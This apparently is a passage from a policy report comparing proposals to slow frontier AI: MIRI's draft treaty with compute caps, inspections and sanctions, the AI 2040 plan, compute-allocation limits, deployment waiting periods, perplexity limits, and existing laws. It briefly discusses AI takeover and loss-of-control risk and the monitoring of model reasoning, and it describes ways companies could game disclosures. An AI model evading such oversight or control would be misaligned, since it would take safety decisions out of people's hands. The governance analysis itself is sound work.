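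The hardware limit makes the training limits easier to enforce, since 16 unmonitored H100s would need about two years to reach the cap. Few individuals own that many chips, but MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory might. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the hardware limit. The post-training limit is harder to enforce, because 16 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. MIRI accepts that the hardware limit might have to be lowered to eight chips.

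### What stays legal

People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could keep their data centres. Within 120 days, owners would have to register every cluster above the hardware limit and bring it under monitoring. For a small cluster, this could mean moving the chips to a larger site and using them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, though the council could limit annual production. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

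Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and some important scientific models fall under that limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. That is roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the point where monitoring would start.

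Developers training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the technical body all their code and training data, and use only methods on an approved list. In any country, both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to be present and approve the run in writing. The technical body could also examine the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities or behaviour were worrying.

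Exemptions could ease the restrictions, and the draft mentions medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations as candidates. The Director-General would decide whether an activity was safe, and either the United States or China could veto the exemption. Developers with an exemption could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or could expect approval for a smaller run unless officials had a reason to refuse. The article on exemptions doesn't specify a test that would qualify an applicant or a deadline for a decision.

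A variant of the treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article IV of this variant, an exemption needs a two-thirds vote of the council. Developers of medium-sized models may also go ahead if they hear nothing for 30 days, although officials can extend that period.

Exemptions for specialised AI make the cap more specific to safety, but developers of general-purpose models have no similar exemption. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

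### Restrictions on research

The research rules apply however little computing a project uses. They cover four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training across many sites to avoid monitoring;
- better manufacturing of AI chips; and
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let officials review it. Countries would have to stop prohibited work and could not fund, teach or publish it. A graduate student who tested a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models on a single chip could break these rules, even though her training run was thousands of times below the size that requires approval.

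Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They worry about sudden advances as well as the steady threefold gain in efficiency each year. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that someone might find a very different approach that needs very little computing.

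The draft treaty permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. This research could be hard to keep separate from work on general-purpose AI. A medical team might find a better way to train its own model and then realise that the method also works for general-purpose ones. To deal with such accidental discoveries, the draft requires each country to create a secure channel for reporting and containing them.

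To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that seem risky. The authors think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, although an estimated 70,000 people from the wider field attend the main AI conferences. They admit that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to find. They also suggest supporting AI researchers who lose their jobs. After the Cold War, an international centre did something similar for Soviet nuclear scientists, keeping them in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

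### Inspections, sanctions and force

A country accused of breaking the treaty would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the accuser could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year.

The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China, where inspections matter most, could each block inspections of their own sites. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and both countries could still investigate through their intelligence services. The treaty also offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers. Even so, a suspicious government might have to act on incomplete evidence.

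Penalties begin with extra monitoring, loss of hardware and economic sanctions. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, the treaty allows "protective actions", in which a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Members could also take these actions against countries that never joined. The attacker would have to act on credible evidence, keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

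The authors argue that countries would probably use force against a superintelligence project anyway, and that clear rules would deter violations and limit abuse. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. A threat of force is much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and an attack on either could start a far worse war.

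A member could leave after giving a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The authors acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

### How the halt would end and what it would cost

The treaty has no expiry date, and its authors think the halt might last for decades. They suggest several conditions for ending it. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Experts would have to agree that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored international project to continue development. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment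 or the concentration of power.

The authors leave the details open. No company or country could satisfy these conditions alone, and the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the rules. The authors see this requirement as protection against short-term political pressure, but it also means the halt could outlast the danger if either country benefited from the halt. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

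Scher and colleagues concede several costs:

- The world would give up beneficial AI capabilities.
- Industry and financial markets would suffer losses.
- The United States would give up its lead in AI.
- Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets.
- Governments could abuse their new powers, although the authors think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

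They also accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and propose reaching it in stages.

In 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the draft concentrated on preventing new ones. It warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more intrusive monitoring. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point is near. The draft's research rules would forbid people to use existing models for prohibited work, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do.

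### Other proposed caps

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that four specified amounts of computing: *A Narrow Path* (a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft and Aguirre's essay. Two years before *A Narrow Path*, Miotti (2023) had proposed a much lower limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

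| Proposal | Training cap (FLOP) | Lower threshold for oversight (FLOP) | Time to reach the cap on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | 3 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 3 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none listed | 28 hours |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 4 months |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 4 months |

The highest proposed caps are a thousand times the lowest. The authors disagree about the size at which training runs become dangerous, and they also intend the cap for different purposes.

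The treaty Miotti proposed in 2023 would have banned the best models of its day as too dangerous. It would have prohibited training above 10^24 FLOP, as well as possessing or using any model that had taken more. GPT-4, released that year, took about twenty times that much computing to train. Miotti cited testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within two or three years AI could help people make biological weapons. The MIRI draft has the same cap but would let people keep using the models they already have.

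*A Narrow Path* raised the cap to 10^27 FLOP, but its other restrictions are strict. According to Aguirre, it would channel all frontier development through a single international organisation and ban some kinds of AI. It also requires a licence for training runs above a threshold well below the cap.

In Aguirre's own plan, the cap is a last line of defence against superintelligence. He thinks the most acute danger comes from systems that combine great autonomy, broad abilities and expert-level intelligence, which can't be identified by counting FLOP. Developers of such systems would therefore need government approval whatever the system's size, and would be liable for any harm even if they had not been careless. When Aguirre proposed the cap in March 2025, no known model had reached it. It is still twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. He doubts that anything but a quite low cap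 would prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society.

If a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, Aguirre's total also includes the computing used for that other model. This would close the gap that adversarial distillation leaves in an ordinary cap, provided the developer admitted where the data came from. He would also limit the speed of a running AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, because a system that works too fast could be dangerous even if its training stayed under the cap.

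Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that the amount of computing is a better first warning than tests for dangerous abilities, which can miss risks nobody has thought of, though they do not try to locate the danger precisely. Broad tests of ability would help officials keep the limit up to date. For example, officials could lower it if a new model matched an older one with half the computing. Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 FLOP figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper as a ban, but the paper presents it as a common figure in regulatory proposals, where crossing it brings closer scrutiny, which suggests a trigger threshold rather than a cap.

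### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends an international agreement to slow AI development without holding capabilities at their present level. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which uncontrolled development ends in disaster. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

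The plan depends on joint regulation by the US and China. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, describes a scenario in which a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it is losing control, but its analysts warn that China will carry on if America slows down alone. According to the podcast page *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two governments then make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

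Under the deal, AI research becomes transparent, and other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. A country that can see its rivals' research and is close to their level has less reason to fear a secret breakthrough. Controls on large data centres and advanced chips keep any country from suddenly turning a big cluster into a superintelligence project. The blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* says these steps address the dangers that humans could lose control of AI and that a few executives or officials could gain a monopoly over it.

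Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, but Kokotajlo told the publication, "We're not exactly de-growthers." According to the podcast page, economic growth would roughly double every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Plan A could therefore preserve many more of AI's benefits than the MIRI treaty, but it would also allow much more disruption. It would be harder to administer in one respect, because inspectors can compare a training run with a fixed number of FLOP, whereas a ban on runaway progress requires someone to judge when automated research is becoming too fast. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably recognise dangerous capabilities in advance. If they are right, a gradual advance could go too far before regulators noticed. But if regulators can learn to recognise the danger in time,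 a halt lasting decades would give up progress that Plan A could safely allow.

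## Limits on how AI companies use their computing

Several proposals limit how much of a company's computing goes into making AI more capable, or how soon a new model can help with that work. They don't cap the size of a training run or the company's total computing. Most would apply only to the few companies developing the most advanced AI, and a single government could adopt them without a treaty.

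Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes three types of pacing:

- Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing, that go into AI development.
- Safety gates require a company to meet a safety standard before it goes further.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time.

Leicht would use all three in sequence. He expects US politicians to try to slow AI down soon, even if no one has worked out how. Without a plan, they might shut down one or two companies, ban new models, or order companies to use all their computing to serve customers. He also separates pacing from safety regulation. Slower progress would give legislators and cyberdefenders time to react, which could make heavier intervention unnecessary.

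A limit on how a company allocates its computing is an input limit, while a compulsory wait before a new model can help build the next one is a speed limit. IFP's proposal is closer to a safety gate, because it would move resources out of automated AI research only after that research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

### How an allocation limit would work

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an allocation limit in detail. Both work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. They want AI companies to disclose how they use their computing, and then to move much of it from capabilities research, which makes models more capable, to customers and safety work. The disclosures would take four steps:

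1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, including who started it, how long it ran and on which chips. If an AI agent started the job, the record links to that agent, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated work. For customers' jobs, the record shows whether the results later went into training.
2. **Classification.** Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and convert chip hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Capabilities work includes training, experiments with new methods, preparing data, and running AI models to help with any of these.
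3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the share of computing that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as something other than capabilities work.
4. **Audit.** An independent auditor, such as an evaluator already embedded in the company, checks the figures.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

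| Use of computing | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' jobs that later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Real companies may start from a lower figure, because all research and training, including safety work, used only about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

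Customers would get more than twice as much computing as before, so people could use existing models more, and probably more cheaply. Organisations outside the AI industry could still use their own chips as they do now. But because the percentage is fixed, a company could not avoid the limit by showing that it had made its models safe.

### The estimate of a one-year delay

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A delay of about that length is plausible given how fast AI companies' computing is growing. In the example above, capabilities work takes 66% of computing, counting the customers' jobs that feed into training, so a 15% cap would cut it by a factor of 4.4. OpenAI's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, and a company growing that fast would return to its original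 amount of computing for capabilities work after about 13 months.

The recovery time depends on the starting percentage and how fast the company's total computing grows. A company that started at 50% would recover in about ten months. If its total computing only doubled each year, the company in the example would need just over two years.

The time needed to recover lost computing also differs from the delay in reaching a given capability. The company would keep its existing models and methods, and its researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, so cutting computing by three-quarters might slow progress by much less than three-quarters. But automated research builds on itself, so slower progress this year would leave the company with weaker AI systems for doing research next year. The delay depends heavily on how much computing affects research speed, which experts dispute.

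The estimate also holds only if every leading company complies, because one company outside the limit could start an intelligence explosion alone. Dean and Larsen published their proposal about six weeks before January 2027. They say they are not very confident in any detail of it, and they doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place, such as Plan A or the MIRI treaty.

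### Misreporting

Leicht's immediate objection to input limits is that companies could easily game them. Dean and Larsen agree that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat. Executives could lie about the figures, or employees could hide work from them. A company could also stay within the reported limit without lying outright, by classifying borderline projects in its own favour or having research done on another firm's chips.

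Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. That is still large compared with a 15% cap. If the 6% means percentage points of total computing, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allowed.

The proposal would first place the disclosures under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI companies, and later move them into financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. Chief executives and boards would then want to check the figures themselves.

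Other kinds of pacing have the same weakness. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on the inputs to AI research, even one that doesn't mention computing, needs verified disclosure. For example, a company that had promised not to use its newest model for research could break the promise on chips that nobody was monitoring.

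### Four options for the US government

Three months before Dean and Larsen's proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for domestic regulation. The group wrote it in about a week, in response to the open letter from AI company employees, and called the ideas tentative.

| Option | Example | A drawback the group describes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use 100% of their computing to serve outside customers | Companies might stockpile training data for later |
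| Minimum shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for openly published safety work | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less capable |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| Limit on risk | Each company keeps existential risk below 1% a month | The result depends on the assessors' judgement |

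The minimum shares would leave 5% of computing for capabilities research. The group's model of the effects assumes that the safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would. Companies would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI. Otherwise, a company could count a job as serving customers and then use the results to train its next model.

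The group considers the limit on risk the best option if governments can carry it out well. Independent assessors with access to a company's systems would estimate the chance of catastrophe over a coming period. A company could then advance faster if it had good evidence of safety or chose a safer but less efficient design.

The 1% figure comes from an example in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, so a longer takeoff would need a stricter limit. The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

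Estimates like these are highly vulnerable to pressure from companies, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule that sets a fixed share of computing applies equally to every company, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

All four options also face the objection that China would carry on. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods, and estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. MIRI estimates only about six months. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a ninefold advantage in computing gives the United States room to slow down. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal.

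### Safety work that also advances capabilities

If a rule reserves computing for safety research, regulators need a way to distinguish that research from other AI work. Training models on human ratings, for instance, began partly as a safety technique and later helped turn language models into popular commercial chatbots. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with other aims, and a company will understand its own experiments better than a regulator can.

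Dean and Larsen would count any job that advances capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This makes cheating harder, but it could discourage useful safety research, because mixed projects would compete with ordinary training for the same 15%.

The AI Futures Project would instead require companies to publish the research they do with their safety allocation. A company that used the allocation to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less informative about frontier models. The group would start with a minimum allocation of about 5%, let companies withhold some details with approval, and raise the share to 25% if the arrangement worked.

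Giving safety research more computing also means taking it from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a company that divides its computing between customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the model, taking computing from capabilities research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but delays better services for customers. Taking it from customers does not change the pace of progress.

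In Gan's main scenario, a safety programme paid for by customers and concentrated early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When the starting risk was 25%, it fell to 14%. Both results were within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. This challenges proposals to move computing from research to customers, because in this model the extra safety work accounts for nearly all the reduction in risk and slowing capabilities research adds little. The percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, a rate nobody has measured.

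### Waiting periods

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin immediately, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Parekh reports that the company calls its voluntary measures experiments, so it has not promised to keep them permanently.

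Anthropic's chief executive wants similar limits in law. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists speed limits among five principles for legislation. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A waiting period slows the cycle in which each new model helps build a better one. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and normally starts using it for research immediately. A 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for about 15% of the three months. With a 90-day wait, researchers would get each model only when the next one was finished, so they would always be one generation behind. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would put them three generations behind.

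One objection to Anthropic's 14-day wait is that it is too short. The Straits Times links the gap between that wait and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the company would lose less ground by waiting longer.

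Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may set capabilities back by less than six weeks, since a company can keep experimenting and improving existing models before pretraining starts.

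Some critics think voluntary steps like these fall far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

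A cap on research computing slows progress at once, while a waiting period matters more after AI systems have taken over most of the research, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Elifland and Romeo, 2026). Elifland and Romeo, both from the AI Futures Project, slightly prefer the cap but would ideally use both. In August their group had advised choosing between minimum shares and a rule on older models.

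A waiting period might also be easier for people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly to accept. If they are right, newer models would add little to research, so companies would lose little by waiting.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed limiting how well a model can predict text. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, and that companies could compare their progress by measuring how well their models predict.

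For each token in a text, a model calculates a probability, p, for the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives two of these figures, and Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast for the next stage.

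| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models begin to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In Leicht's terms, this is a safety gate that closes when a measure of capability reaches the limit.

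A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a training cap because it also covers better pretraining methods, which lower a model's perplexity even when the FLOP stay the same. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

Kaplan responded for Anthropic in December by publishing the company's loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but he sees serious problems with using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan expects companies under a loss limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which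 he says "may be a more dangerous path".

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% range 35% to 75%). On that estimate, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the pattern may not hold for the leading companies, especially once a limit gives them a reason to concentrate on post-training.

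Comparing companies is also difficult because each uses its own code for the test and divides text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token but averages 0.6 when the word is split into two, even though the model predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are.

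Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test texts. They worry more about companies gaming the measurement. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test texts a probability of zero, so its measured perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

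Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held. When it ended, or when someone broke it, a company could use all those methods at once and advance very quickly. They still support the proposal because they think some delay is better than none, and that companies could add limits on research methods and post-training once they had a common standard. Pachocki's essay does not specify who would judge compliance, and Larsen and colleagues want an independent body to do it.

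### Whether US law already permits such orders

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order companies to slow down today with little preparation, but that some of its options may need approval from Congress. It also says creating an agency with the power to compel audits may take a new law. It does not give a detailed legal argument for these views.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely source of existing legal authority for such limits. It lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The revoked 2023 executive order used the Act to require reports from AI developers, so there would be a precedent for requiring figures on computing use. Ordering a company to stop using its own chips for research would be much more unusual. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

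The courts might well reject such an order. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. In 2022 it ruled that federal agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Redirecting half of the leading AI companies' computing would probably count as such a decision. Disclosure is therefore the easiest part of these proposals to require under existing law, while compulsory shares and waiting periods would be much safer from legal challenge under a new statute.

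Companies can adopt limits on their own, as Anthropic has. An agreement between competitors, such as a common perplexity limit, could raise questions under antitrust law, which restricts agreements that reduce competition.

A state could also act, unless Congress overrode its law. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines an allocation limit with a waiting period. Both would start on April 1, 2027, and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

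Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of the organisations sponsoring it. They hope it could gain a year or so, but call that quite optimistic. Their main concern is that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. As methods improve, a new model below that threshold could do better research than the older, larger models that the waiting period allows, so companies could comply while barely slowing down. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing, and would not require independent checks of the reported shares until October 2028, 18 months after the limit took effect.

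## Near-term safety steps that leave the amount of computing alone

Governments can also make AI companies assess, test and report on their models without limiting how much computing they use. Compute then serves only as a threshold for deciding who has to comply. The main steps are risk assessment, testing before release, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The European Union and California already require some of these steps, and New York will from January 2027, but hosting outside evaluators is still voluntary.

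### Risk assessment

In a risk assessment, a developer works out which catastrophes its model might contribute to, how to check for them and what to do if the danger is too high. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for this, called a frontier AI framework. They must also publish a summary of their assessment before releasing a new frontier model. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's breach of its own framework. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

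A model can also cause harm before release, while the company is testing it or using it for research. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state summaries of those risks, by default every three months. Amodei's November proposal would require companies to act earlier, with an assessment every time they start training a frontier model or deploy a new one internally, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would share the most sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.

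### Testing before release

Tests check whether a model can do dangerous things and whether its safeguards work. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest models must run such tests themselves, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any before releasing a model.

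In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing by outsiders, modeled on aircraft safety. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws because it thought the dangers were too unclear for legislators to target well. Amodei argues that Claude Mythos Preview changed this by showing how much a frontier model could do in cybersecurity. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

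Under the June plan, a government agency or an authorised private organisation would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use, Stanton reports. Such an order could restrict a company as much as a training cap would, but it would depend on evidence about the model's danger rather than its size.

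A testing law can also be weaker than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework that would make developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, for evaluation. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The law's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute also questions the framework's reliance on a new industry of private assessors. It thinks a government body could do the work faster, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

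### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Officials use incident reports to learn about failures that assessments and tests did not prevent. Large developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Officials can fine companies that fail to report.

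Whistleblower protection addresses cases where a company's managers ignore or hide a danger. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send employees monthly updates on their reports. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover legal fees. SB 53's protections don't cover most engineers and contractors, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the law.

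### How three laws use compute thresholds

None of these laws forbids training above its threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^26 FLOP | above 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | none | above $500 million a year | above $500 million a year |
| Deadline for incident reports | without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
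| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or recall it. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

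New York's law closely follows California's after amendments in 2026. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated much lower fines and the removal of that ban before she signed it. The final law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

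The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds now matters because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so SB 53's definition of a frontier model may not cover them. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have duties for that model in the EU but none under SB 53, even if the developer were based in San Francisco. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but a company that wanted to avoid SB 53 could plan its training to stay below 10^26 FLOP.

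### Federal measures in 2026

The federal government relied on voluntary agreements in 2026. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, and called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy. In August, leading companies met officials at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had not published the rules and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

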